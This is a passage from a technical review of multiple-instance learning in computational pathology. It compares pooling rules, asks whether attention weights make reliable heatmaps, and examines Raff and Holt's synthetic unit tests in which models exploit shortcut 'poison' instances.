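| Conjunctive MIL | conjunctive | 0.95 | 0.95 |

SA-AbMILP and TransMIL exchange information between instances before pooling, and their instance scores are barely better than chance. Their bag AUCs do not reflect this weakness. In a separate test of bag classification, mi-Net had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.33, against 0.77 for attention pooling and 0.75 for conjunctive pooling. Mi-Net's low score is unsurprising because the label "both a 3 and a 5" depends on two kinds of instance, as in the beach problem.

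### What the argument does not establish

The experiments favour conjunctive pooling, but the proof is much weaker than the conclusions it supports, partly because of how it defines instance risk. Jang and Kwon pair each training instance with the label of its bag and define instance risk as error against that label. By this standard, calling the fat on a tumour slide "tumour" is correct, so a model could have a low instance risk and a useless heatmap.

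The argument that conjunctive pooling can learn instance labels also has a gap. Jang and Kwon set the risk of a weighted sum of predictions equal to the weighted sum of the separate risks without justifying this, and in general the two are not equal. For example, if a positive bag has two equally weighted instances with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the bag prediction is 0.5. This gives a logarithmic loss of 0.69, but the average of the two separate losses is 1.20. The proof of the general condition has a similar gap. It uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which requires a limit on how far each instance can move the total, but Jang and Kwon use the average error in place of that limit and assume it is about zero.

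The conclusion is also wrong if taken as a guarantee of correct instance labels. On the spoon-and-fork photographs, a conjunctive model could put all its weight on forks, because no pooling rule can recover a distinction that the bag labels do not contain. With a linear classifier, attention and conjunctive pooling are the same function, so either both are learnable or neither is. They differ only in which number someone reads as the instance score.

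Failing the condition does not mean that a model's instance scores are wrong. Jang and Kwon write that such algorithms "cannot guarantee" learnability for instances. PAC learnability requires success on every distribution, so an algorithm that fails on even one does not have it. In Jang and Kwon's table, additive pooling fails the condition yet has an instance AUC of 0.81.

The digit task is also an odd test of the condition. A picture of a 1 counts towards class 2 or class 3 depending on whether the bag contains a 7, so the picture alone is not enough to predict which.

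The requirement to ignore everything outside the instance is also very strict. Jang and Kwon say the conjunctive models of Early and colleagues fail it because they add information about each time point's position to its features. Jang and Kwon tested the use of context on WebTraffic, a synthetic set of website traffic curves in which the location of the telltale pattern is known. They measured the instance ranking by NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for true instances near the top of the list. The basic conjunctive model scored 0.676. Adding a recurrent layer, which carries information along the series, lowered the score to 0.523 when only the instance predictions used it, but raised it to 0.714 when only the attention weights did. Whether or not one accepts the theorems, this is useful evidence for using context to decide how much an instance matters but not to make the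 prediction about that instance.

Under conjunctive pooling, too, instance scores can get worse as bag accuracy improves. In *SEA-Net*, Rehman and Mondal (2026) trained Early and colleagues' model for nearly four times as long. Its accuracy on WebTraffic rose from 0.888 to 0.918, but its NDCG fell from 0.681 to 0.643. They also argue that averaging over a whole series dilutes a few informative time points among hundreds of uninformative ones. In a single run of a smaller model, averaging only the top tenth of the time points for each class raised NDCG from 0.722 to 0.755. Averaging only the top twentieth was worse than averaging the top tenth.

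### Additive contributions and Shapley values

Javed and colleagues designed additive pooling so that the scores on a heatmap add up to the model's output. In the three-patch slide, the contributions of +0.9, +0.6 and −0.1 sum to log-odds of 1.4, or a probability of 0.80. With several classes, each patch has a separate contribution for each class.

They also claim that each contribution is proportional to the patch's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that patch is added, taken over every possible order of adding the patches to an empty slide. Jang and Kwon object that the proof treats a feature already multiplied by its attention weight as if it belonged to the instance alone.

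In the three-patch slide, the attention weights sum to one, so removing a patch changes the weights of the others. Without the inflamed tissue, the weights of the tumour and the fat become 0.75 and 0.25, and the log-odds rise from 1.4 to 2.0. The inflamed patch had a contribution of +0.6, but its presence lowered the log-odds by 0.6. Averaged over all six orders, with an empty slide counted as zero, the Shapley values are 1.84 for the tumour, 0.20 for the inflamed tissue and −0.64 for the fat, which are not proportional to the contributions of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.1. The claim of proportionality does hold if the weights stay fixed as patches are added or removed, but the model recomputes them when it receives a smaller bag. Additive scores break down one prediction exactly, but they can mislead about what would happen if a patch were missing.

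The evidence conflicts on whether additive contributions find tumours better than attention weights do. Javed and colleagues compared the two on CAMELYON16 using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a method finds many tumour patches with few false alarms. Additive contributions scored 0.42 and attention weights from the same model 0.36. The additive model also classified slides better than ordinary attention pooling, with an AUC of 0.846 against 0.750. But Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond accuracy*, found the reverse for patches on the same collection, with an AUPRC of 0.48 for the contributions and 0.62 for the attention weights of the same model. Baručić and Kybic could not reproduce the gain on slides. In their runs, additive pooling did worse than attention pooling on both slides (AUC 0.81 against 0.88) and patches (0.78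 against 0.89).

### Pathology models built around patch predictions

Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues also tested the simplest designs, which predict a probability for each patch and take the mean or the maximum. They trained every model five times on CAMELYON16.

| Pooling rule | Slide AUC | Patch AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of patch predictions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Maximum of patch predictions | 0.77 | 0.55 |
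| Attention | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The model that was best at finding tumour patches was hardly better than chance at recognizing tumour slides. When a slide's score is the average of its patch predictions, a slide with tumour in 1% of its patches scores only 0.01 even if every prediction is perfect. Small errors on thousands of healthy patches can then hide the difference between that slide and a healthy one, although the ranking of patches within the slide can still be good. Max pooling is less affected by this dilution, but its patch results varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 0.20).

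Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues recommend the mean of patch predictions as a trustworthy baseline, but the evidence for this relies heavily on CAMELYON16. Its patch AUPRC was lower than that of attention pooling on the other two collections, at 0.85 against 0.91 on CATCH, a collection of skin tumours from dogs, and 0.79 against 0.82 on a set of human breast cancers. Taking the mean of embeddings instead gave the same slide AUC as the mean of patch predictions on all three collections, so the extra flexibility of pooling features first brought no measurable gain here.

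A different approach, by Baručić and Kybic, keeps attention pooling for the slide and adds a loss for the patches, which are scored with the same classifier as the slide. On a negative slide, each patch has a target of 0, which is always correct under the any-positive rule. On a positive slide, each patch's target is its attention weight divided by the largest weight on the slide, so the most attended patch has a target of 1. Because early attention weights are poor guesses, the patch loss has almost no influence at first and gains more as training proceeds.

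| Model on CAMELYON16 | Slide AUC | Patch AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| Attention pooling with patch loss | 0.879 | 0.923 |
| mi-Net (a smooth maximum of patch predictions) | 0.798 | 0.906 |
| Trained on true patch labels | 0.857 | 0.947 |

The patch loss closed more than half of the gap to training with true patch labels, without making slide classification worse. However, the margins are modest compared with the variation between the five runs, and on a set of group photographs the gain over attention pooling was only 0.01. Baručić and Kybic also removed healthy patches from tumour slides to increase the share of tumour. Ordinary attention pooling then classified slides better and patches worse, as one would expect if a model can miss more positive instances and still classify the slide correctly when there are more of them. With the patch loss, patch performance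 stayed high.

This approach uses attention weights as targets, so it reproduces their errors. If the weights are highest on green ink, the patch loss will train the classifier to label ink as tumour.

Most pathology models rely on a feature extractor already trained on other images. Du, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, examined what happens when the extractor also learns from bag labels. They made bags of 64 small photographs, about five of which showed the object that gave the bag its label, and tested the models on single photographs. With a fixed extractor, models with attention pooling classified 70% of the photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and 46% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. When the extractor was trained too, accuracy fell to chance on both.

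Their remedy is again an objective for single instances. The method makes several distorted copies of each photograph, multiplies the model's predictions for the copies, and trains the model to assign every copy to the class with the highest product. Adding this objective to ordinary attention pooling raised accuracy to 81% and 64%. Computing the attention weights from class predictions instead of features brought it to 89% and 70%, close to the 92% and 71% of a network trained on individually labelled photographs.

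## Attention weights read as detectors of key instances

According to Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, the most common way to make a heatmap in computational pathology is to colour each patch by its attention weight. The model already computes these weights, and a large weight looks like a sign that the patch contains tumour. Jang and Kwon's theorem gave a weak reason to doubt this reading. Better evidence comes from experiments that compare the weights with known instance labels, or that remove patches and record how the prediction changes.

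### The original claim

Ilse and colleagues compute the weights in two steps. A small network gives each instance a raw score based on its features hᵢ:

sᵢ = wᵀ tanh(Vhᵢ)

Training sets the matrix V and the vector w, and the tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax then turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For example, three patches with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier receives only the weighted average of the features, Σ aᵢhᵢ.

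Ilse and colleagues expected the large weights to fall on key instances, and their evidence was visual. They made bags of handwritten digits that were positive if they contained a 9, which is easy to confuse with a 4 or a 7. In an example bag of 13 digits, all the nines had large weights. They also cut 100 microscope images of colon tissue into small patches around the cell nuclei. An image was positive if it contained at least one epithelial cell, the cell type in which colon cancer starts. The bag AUC was 0.97, and an attention heatmap in the paper largely matches a map of the true epithelial cells. By comparison, a network that pooled instance predictions marked only a few of the positive patches.

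Ilse and colleagues concluded that attention weights can produce "a reliable heatmap". Their main text relies on pictures to show this, although the colon images came with labels for 22,444 nuclei, enough to calculate an instance AUC. The heatmaps are also hard to judge because they rescaled the weights in each image so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. The top patch therefore always has full brightness, even in a healthy image where the weights are nearly equal.

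### Why a weight is not evidence

If a bag has two patches and the classifier is linear with no constant term, the bag's log-odds are the sum of the two patches' log-odds, each multiplied by its attention weight.

| Patch | Attention weight | Log-odds of the patch alone | Contribution to the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

The bag has log-odds of 5, or a 99% probability of being positive. All of the evidence comes from patch B, but an attention heatmap would highlight patch A, which has 90% of the attention and log-odds of 0. Removing A would raise B's weight from 0.1 to 1 and the bag's log-odds from 5 to 50, so A only dilutes the evidence. If A's log-odds were −5, A would cancel most of B's contribution but could still have a weight of 0.9.

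Bag labels constrain the contributions but not the weights themselves. Patch B would contribute the same 5 if its weight were 0.5 and its log-odds were 10. A network can therefore learn to separate tumour from healthy tissue through the weights, the features or both. In the extreme case, it gives every patch the same weight and relies only on the features. This is the same as taking the mean of the embeddings, which can classify bags well, but the instance AUC of the weights is then exactly 0.5.

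The softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the weights unchanged. If one slide consists of three tumour patches that each score 5, and another of three healthy patches that each score −3, all six patches get a weight of one-third. The weights on a healthy slide must still sum to one, even though it contains no tumour. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026) write in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* that defining what attention should look like in a negative bag is an open problem.

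### Training the same model a hundred times

These examples show that attention can fail, but not how often it does. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, measured this on synthetic bags of 250 instances with known labels. They used three types of data:

- points in four dimensions, drawn from overlapping bell curves (Gaussians)
- images of handwritten digits
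- measurements of 27 proteins in single cells from breast tumours

They combined each type of data with three label rules. Under the any-positive rule, a bag is positive if it contains a key instance, such as the digit 3. The other two rules use two kinds of key instance, such as 3s and 9s. Under AND, a bag is positive if it contains both kinds, and under XOR, it is positive if it contains exactly one kind.

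For each of the nine tasks, Haab and colleagues tried many network sizes and training settings and kept the five configurations with the best validation accuracy on bags, as someone without instance labels would have to do. They then trained each configuration 100 times from different random starting points and measured how well the attention weights ranked key instances above the others in positive bags.

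| Data | Label rule | Mean instance AUC | Rank correlation between instance AUC and bag accuracy | Single models with poor attention | Ensembles of 20 with poor attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | any-positive | 0.75 | 0 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 0.50 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | any-positive | 0.80 | −0.03 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | −0.01 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
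| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 0.12 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Cells | any-positive | 0.76 | 0 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 0.07 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 0.04 | 10.7% | 0% |

"Poor" here means an instance AUC below about 0.65. This is a lenient standard, because at 0.65 more than a third of the comparisons between a key and a non-key instance are wrong.

On the Gaussian any-positive task, every model reached 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish between them. Haab and colleagues record the correlation as zero in such cases. Yet in one configuration, the instance AUCs of the top models differed by as much as 0.74. The two Gaussian populations overlap so much that even an ideal detector would have an instance AUC of only about 0.92. The worst of these models must therefore have scored below 0.2, so it usually gave key instances less weight than irrelevant ones.

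Bag accuracy was a useful guide to attention quality only on the Gaussian AND and XOR tasks. Some models failed to solve these tasks, and models with lower bag accuracy tended to have worse attention. Even there, high bag accuracy did not guarantee good attention. Among the most accurate tenth of models in one AND configuration, instance AUCs differed by up to 0.69.

When Haab and colleagues plotted the attention of a failed model, it was almost uniform except for a small group of instances, which were not necessarily key instances. The design of the bags probably contributed to this failure. In the any-positive tasks, about half the instances in a positive bag were key instances, so even a plain average of the features would differ clearly between positive and negative bags, and the network hardly needed attention. Haab and colleagues say their results hold for other proportions, except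 when one population is extremely rare or the bags are very small, but they don't report what happens in those cases. Many tumour slides fall under these exceptions, so the failure rates in the table may not apply to them.

Their remedy is to train 20 models and average the attention weights for each instance. Mixing models from different configurations eliminated poor attention on seven of the nine tasks (last column of the table). Using 20 models from one configuration worked less well, leaving 32% of ensembles with poor attention on the Gaussian AND task. Averaging probably helps because a model with nearly uniform attention has little effect on the combined ranking. But it can't correct an error that all the models share, such as having learned to detect green ink.

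Haab and colleagues do not recommend abandoning attention. They found that most of the accurate models had usable weights, and the table supports this for every task except Gaussian AND. They worry that a failure can go unnoticed, so a researcher who trains one accurate model could, by bad luck, plan laboratory experiments around a meaningless pattern.

### Testing heatmaps by removing patches

On real slides without patch labels, researchers can still test whether a heatmap is faithful. The removal test of Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, which they call patch flipping, compares the average outputs of its two runs:

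faithfulness = mean output (lowest removed first) − mean output (highest removed first)

The two-patch bag starts with log-odds of 5, and we can assume that an empty bag has log-odds of 0.

| Score used to rank the patches | Log-odds when removing the highest first | Log-odds when removing the lowest first | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5, 50, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | −25 |
| Prediction for the patch alone | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 50, 0 | +25 |

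As in the original formula, the sum is divided by the number of removals, which is two here and a hundred on a real slide. A random ranking would score zero on average, so attention does worse than random in this example.

The 2026 benchmark applied the test in 60 settings, combining ten prediction tasks, two pretrained feature extractors and three kinds of model. Four of the tasks were classification, two were regression and four were survival prediction. The models used attention pooling, a transformer or Mamba, a newer design for long sequences. On each slide, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked six kinds of heatmap and a random one from 1 (most faithful) to 7.

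| Heatmap | How it scores a patch | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single | the model's prediction for that patch alone | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | the patch's share when the prediction is passed backwards through the layers | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | the output's sensitivity to the patch, accumulated while all features grow from zero to their real values | 2.8 |
| Gradient × input, attention, squared gradient | the sensitivity times the features; the attention weight; the squared sensitivity | between 4.4 and 5.9 |

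Overall, attention was in the same group as the random heatmap, and the three best methods beat this group by a wide margin. LRP was the most faithful method for transformers, and Single was the most faithful for the other two model designs.

Attention did better in classification than in regression or survival prediction. In one setting with attention pooling on CAMELYON16, it was not significantly less faithful than integrated gradients. Attention weights don't show whether a patch counts for or against a prediction, which may explain much of this pattern. A ranking scores well in patch flipping when evidence for the prediction is at the top and evidence against it is at the bottom, but attention can put both at the top. This matters less when the task is to find tumour, where healthy patches are mostly irrelevant, than in survival prediction, where some patches are evidence for the prediction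 and others are evidence against it.

An earlier study by much the same group found a similar difference between tasks. Hense and colleagues removed patches from the highest score down and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, so a lower number means a more faithful heatmap. These are their results for models with attention pooling, on slides that the model classified correctly:

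| Task | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| HPV infection in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention performed similarly to the alternatives at finding tumour but hardly better than random at predicting HPV, a virus that causes some of these cancers. The researchers had adapted LRP to MIL themselves, so they had an interest in LRP doing well. Their larger benchmark is more convincing on this point, because the simpler Single method did slightly better there.

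The Single method can also fail, because it ignores context. Hense and colleagues describe a slide for which a transformer predicted an HPV score close to 0. When the same model received the patches one at a time, each scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The heatmap was useless for explaining the prediction, which must have depended on how the patches combined.

Patch flipping also has limits, because it relies on the assumption that a slide with missing patches is an ordinary input for the model, which may not always be true. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained their models on samples of 2,048 patches, but near the end of a flipping run only a small, highly selected set remains. The model's output for such a set may be a poor guide to how it treats whole slides.

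The test also measures only how faithfully the scores reflect what a model uses. Attention's low ranks therefore show that it is a poor guide to how these models make predictions, but not that it is bad at finding tumour.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also ran a small test of correctness on breast cancer slides from four patients. A laboratory technique called spatial transcriptomics had measured gene activity at many points on each slide. The researchers divided the slides into squares of up to 10 × 10 patches and trained a transformer to predict the total activity of a gene in each square, an example of the sum rule. They then compared the heatmap with the measured activity of each patch. For the gene FASN, the three best methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, their correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention had lower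 correlations for both genes. The more faithful heatmaps were also more correct in this test, but four slides and two genes are too few for a general conclusion, especially as the researchers chose genes that the model could predict.

### Evidence for and against a label

Attention weights can fail to separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. In a digit task from Hense and colleagues, 4, 6 and 8 count in favour of a positive label and 5, 7 and 9 count against it. A bag is positive if it contains more distinct favourable digits than distinct unfavourable ones. They scored each heatmap by how well it ranked the favourable digits at the top and the unfavourable ones at the bottom, averaging two areas under the precision-recall curve. Attention pooling had a bag AUC of 0.97, but its weights scored only 0.45, compared with 0.42 for random scores. On the same model, LRP scored 0.91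 and Single 0.89.

This test is hard for attention because half of the score depends on identifying evidence against a label, which the weights cannot express. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) shows this with another digit task from the same benchmark. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it contains a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it contains both and class 0 if it contains neither. A 9 is therefore evidence for class 2 but against class 1. Ordinary attention scored 0.87 for finding the supporting digits. When the score also included digits that counted against the label, it fell to 0.53, which implies a score of only about 0.19 for the opposing digits alone.

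Chraki and colleagues had to reverse the attention ranking to score evidence against the label, so the digits with the least attention counted as the strongest opposing evidence. But a digit with little attention is usually irrelevant, whereas evidence against the label affects the prediction and may well have a large weight.

*Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out that heatmaps highlight influential regions but do not explain how the model combines the evidence from them. Even with signs, a map that highlights both an 8 and a 9 looks the same whether the model requires both digits or would accept either. The paper's method instead measures how closely a model's behaviour matches a readable rule, such as one requiring two types of tissue.

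### Attempts to repair attention

Several groups have tried to make the weights more informative by changing how the model learns them. In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (2026), Chraki, Marza and colleagues compare the learned weights with random ones during training and reward the model when the learned weights contribute more to the prediction. On four pathology tasks, slide classification was about as good as with other strong methods. The weights were also more faithful than those from ordinary attention pooling, in that removing the patches with the most attention reduced the model's confidence more.

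The same group's *CAR-MIL* replaces the random weights with a second set of learned weights. Both sets use the same features and the same classifier. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

total loss = classification loss + α × separation loss + λ × distance loss

The classification loss applies to the predictions from the original weights. The separation loss is low when the original weights support the true class more strongly than the second set does. The distance loss keeps the raw attention scores in the two sets close together, and α and λ control the balance. Training therefore pushes the second set to weaken the correct prediction with as small a change as possible, which can be done by shifting weight from supporting instances to opposing ones.

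On the task with 8s and 9s, this raised the combined score from 0.53 to 0.90, but the score for supporting digits stayed at 0.87. The gain came entirely from the separate map for opposing evidence. In a harder task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 matters only if there is also a 1 or a 3. On that task, the score for supporting digits also rose, from 0.77 to 0.86, and the bag AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.94.

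Harvey and colleagues aim for correct weights rather than faithful ones. They studied CT scans, where each bag is a whole scan and each instance is one slice. Radiologists labelled all of the more than four million slices in the three collections, but the models were trained only on scan labels. As a baseline, Harvey and colleagues gave every scan the same bell curve of weights, centred on the middle slice, regardless of the images. The table gives the instance AUC in positive scans.

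| Source of the slice scores | Head (bleeding) | Chest (blood clots) | Abdomen (injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Bell curve that ignores the images | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Attention with Normal Guidance | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on slice labels | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The fixed bell curve beat ordinary attention on all three collections. It works because abnormal slices are more common near the middle of a scan, a pattern the attention model failed to learn from thousands of examples.

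Normal Guidance makes use of the tendency of abnormal slices to be next to each other. At each training step, it calculates the average position and spread of the attention, then penalizes the weights for departing from a bell curve with that centre and width. The centre can move depending on the images. On chest scans, this raised the instance AUC from 0.56 to 0.87, as high as that of the classifier trained on slice labels. The bag AUC barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.68. Two models that were almost equally good at classifying scans therefore differed greatly in how well they found the abnormal slices, and it would have been impossible to tell from scan labels alone which was better at this.

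The smooth curve that Normal Guidance imposes helps little if the attention has not found roughly the right place. Harvey and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic scans in which a block of 12 neighbouring instances differed slightly from the rest. Adding it to attention pooling made almost no difference to the instance AUC (0.54 against 0.55), although a version for transformers, with a separate bell curve for each of several sets of weights, raised it from 0.59 to 0.71. Harvey and colleagues also warn that weights closer to the radiologists' labels did not necessarily cause the prediction. They cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 argument about attention in language models, that shuffling the weights can leave predictions much the same.

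### The best case for attention

Reading attention weights as detectors is most defensible when there is one kind of key instance, it is rare, and no instance is evidence against the label. Finding a small tumour in a lymph node is close to this case. Suppose one of a slide's 5,000 patches contains tumour and has log-odds of 50, while the others have log-odds of 0. With equal weights, the slide would have log-odds of only 0.01. To reach log-odds of 3, or a probability of 95%, the tumour patch needs a weight of 0.06, which is 300 times the average. Unless the features can grow enormously, the network can't classify this slide correctly without giving the tumour patch an exceptional weight. Key instances were common in the bags of Haab and colleagues, so the network didn't need to give any of them an exceptional weight.

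The results on tumour slides fit this argument. In both patch-removal studies, attention was closest to the other methods on CAMELYON16. In Baručić and Kybic's experiments, attention pooling had a patch AUC of 0.89 on that dataset without patch labels, and Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues found that the weights located tumour better than additive contributions from the same model did. A ranking this good may be enough for someone who only wants to know where to look first on a slide.

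However, the argument guarantees a large weight for at least one tumour patch, but not for all of them, so on a slide with a thousand tumour patches, most could still have small weights. Harmless patches can also have even larger weights, as patch A did. When the classifier is linear, showing the conjunctive scores instead of the weights would remove patch A from the heatmap with almost no extra computation.

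Attention weights can mislead even when the task is to find tumour. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* examined attention models that detect the spread of breast cancer. It added or removed patches of tissue and recorded how the predictions changed. Some of the models overlooked small tumours or responded to tissue that contained no tumour, and the attention maps often highlighted regions with no direct influence on the prediction.

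## Synthetic tests that show models breaking the any-positive rule

A pathology model that responds to tissue without tumour has learned something other than the intended rule, but real slides differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) built artificial bags for which there are far fewer possible explanations. A model can fit the training labels by following the intended rule or by using a shortcut. The test bags reverse the shortcut, so a model that relied on it misclassifies them. Raff and Holt call these datasets algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks programmers use to catch known errors.

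### The presence test

The simplest test checks whether a model predicts "positive" because a positive instance is present. Each instance is a list of 16 random numbers, and there are four kinds:

| Kind of instance | Average of each number | Standard deviation | Hidden label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wide positive | 0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Shifted positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison | −10 | 0.3 | 0 |

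An algorithm fills the bags as follows:

- A negative training bag gets one poison instance and several background instances.
- A positive training bag gets one to four positive instances and several background instances. A coin flip decides whether each positive instance is wide or shifted.
- A negative test bag gets only background instances.
- A positive test bag gets the same contents as a positive training bag, plus one poison instance.

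Raff and Holt write that the two positive kinds never occur together in training, but with these coin flips about half of the positive bags contain both. The discrepancy doesn't affect the logic of the test.

The positive instances are fairly easy to recognize. The mean of an instance's 16 numbers is about 0 for background and about 1 for the shifted kind, a difference of four standard deviations. But the poison is much easier, because all its numbers are close to −10.

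Two simple rules fit the training bags:

| Bag | "Positive if it contains a positive instance" | "Positive if it contains no poison" |
|---|---|---|
| Training, negative | negative | negative |
| Training, positive | positive | positive |
| Test, negative | negative | **positive** |
| Test, positive | positive | **negative** |

The no-poison rule gets every test bag wrong (in bold). It also breaks the any-positive rule, under which adding a harmless instance to a bag can never change the bag's label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Correlation to Causation*, prove that max pooling has the same property. If S(B) is the highest instance score in bag B, then adding a set of instances A gives

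S(B ∪ A) = max{S(B), S(A)} ≥ S(B)

A model with max pooling therefore can't learn the no-poison rule, which requires the score to fall when a poison instance joins a bag of background instances. A model that pools features first can learn it, because its classifier can treat traces of poison in the pooled features as evidence against a positive label. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) identifies this classifier, an unconstrained layer after pooling, as the flaw that the failing models share.

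A model fails Raff and Holt's criterion if its training AUC is above 0.5 and its test AUC is below 0.5. Guessing would give about 0.5 on both, so a model with a test AUC clearly below 0.5 must have learned a pattern that is reversed in the test data.

A model can separate positive from negative training bags by combining both cues, but their proof, which lists the possible contents of those bags, allows only the two rules in the table. Suppose a model adds 10 to a bag's score for a positive instance and subtracts 15 for poison. Positive test bags then score −5 and negative ones 0, so the model fails with an AUC of 0. If it subtracts only 5 for poison, positive test bags score 5 and it passes with an AUC of 1. Failing therefore shows that the shortcut outweighed the real evidence, but a model can pass while still using the shortcut.

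### Which models used the poison

Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000.

| Network | Basis of the bag prediction | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | highest instance prediction | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | most positive instance | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | pooled features | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MIL pooling | pooled features, the basis of attention MIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
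| TransMIL | transformer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | graph of instances | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | Hopfield network, a form of associative memory | 0.495 | 0.488 |

The four networks with a test AUC of 0.000 also had a test accuracy of 0.000, so they misclassified essentially all of the 10,000 bags. All four had a perfect training AUC, so their training performance did not predict this failure.

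CausalMIL (2022) was the only recent network in the comparison to pass. It compresses each instance into a few hidden factors and is designed to separate those that cause a positive label from those that merely accompany it. Like mi-Net, it bases the bag prediction on the most positive instance.

Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network among the failures, but its training AUC of 0.495 does not meet their criterion for failure. They report that it struggled to learn the training data even when they varied its size and number of layers. It didn't meet the criterion on their other two tests either. The presence test therefore showed four popular networks using a shortcut and a fifth, the Hopfield network, failing to learn.

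Older support vector machines showed the same division. mi-SVM and MI-SVM, which build in the any-positive rule, had a test AUC of 1.000, while NSK and STK, which compare whole bags, had a test AUC of 0.000.

### Two tests for bags that need both kinds of instance

Raff and Holt's other two tests use a threshold rule, under which a bag is positive if several kinds of instance each occur a minimum number of times. Both tests use two kinds, and each must occur at least once, much as a beach photograph needs both sand and water.

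In the poisoned pair test, a negative bag contains one instance of one of the two kinds, and a positive bag contains one to four instances of each. As in the earlier test, poison appears in every negative bag during training, but in the positive bags instead at test time.

In the frequency test, which has no poison, a negative training bag has one or two instances of a single kind, while a positive one has one or two of each kind. A model that counted these instances without distinguishing the kinds would get a training AUC of 0.94. The negative test bags contain 35 to 40 instances of a single kind, so it would rank every negative test bag above every positive one.

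| Network | Presence, test AUC | Poisoned pair, test AUC | Frequency, test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| MIL pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |

Different models fail different tests. MIL pooling used the poison in the presence test but ignored it in the poisoned pair test, perhaps because the genuine instances in that test vary little and are easy to recognize. TransMIL used the poison in both of those tests but learned to require both kinds of instance in the frequency test. CausalMIL technically passed all three, but its AUC of 0.500 on the poisoned pair test means that it learned nothing useful there. mi-Net technically failed the frequency test with a score of 0.496, although with 10,000 test bags a difference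 this small from 0.5 could be chance.

Some of the poisoned pair results are hard to accept as they stand. Raff and Holt give MI-Net a test accuracy of 0.000 on this test. With a single cut-off, that would mean every positive bag scored below every negative one, so the AUC should be 0 rather than the reported 0.827.

The score of 0.000 for mi-Net is also puzzling. Raff and Holt attribute it to overfitting and say that removing the poison from the test bags makes no difference. But a positive test bag has similar background to a negative one, at least one instance of whichever kind the negative bag contains, and further instances. With true max pooling, the positive bag should therefore score higher at least half the time, however badly the network has overfitted. Either the network did not take an exact maximum or the code differed from the published algorithm.

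The support vector machines behaved much more as expected. A max-pooling model can reach an AUC of at most about 0.84 on the poisoned pairs. If it gives one kind the higher score, it can separate positive bags from the half of the negative bags that lack this kind. In the other half, it ranks the pair correctly only when the best of the positive bag's one to four instances outscores the negative bag's single one, which happens 68% of the time on average. The test AUCs of mi-SVM and MI-SVM were 0.818 and 0.828, close to the 0.84 limit.

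Dhrubo and colleagues, who include Raff and Holt, later designed a network that passed all three tests, with AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915. It learns a set of concept vectors, finds the instance that best matches each concept, and scores the bag by its least satisfied concept:

score = minₖ maxⱼ (vⱼ · cₖ)

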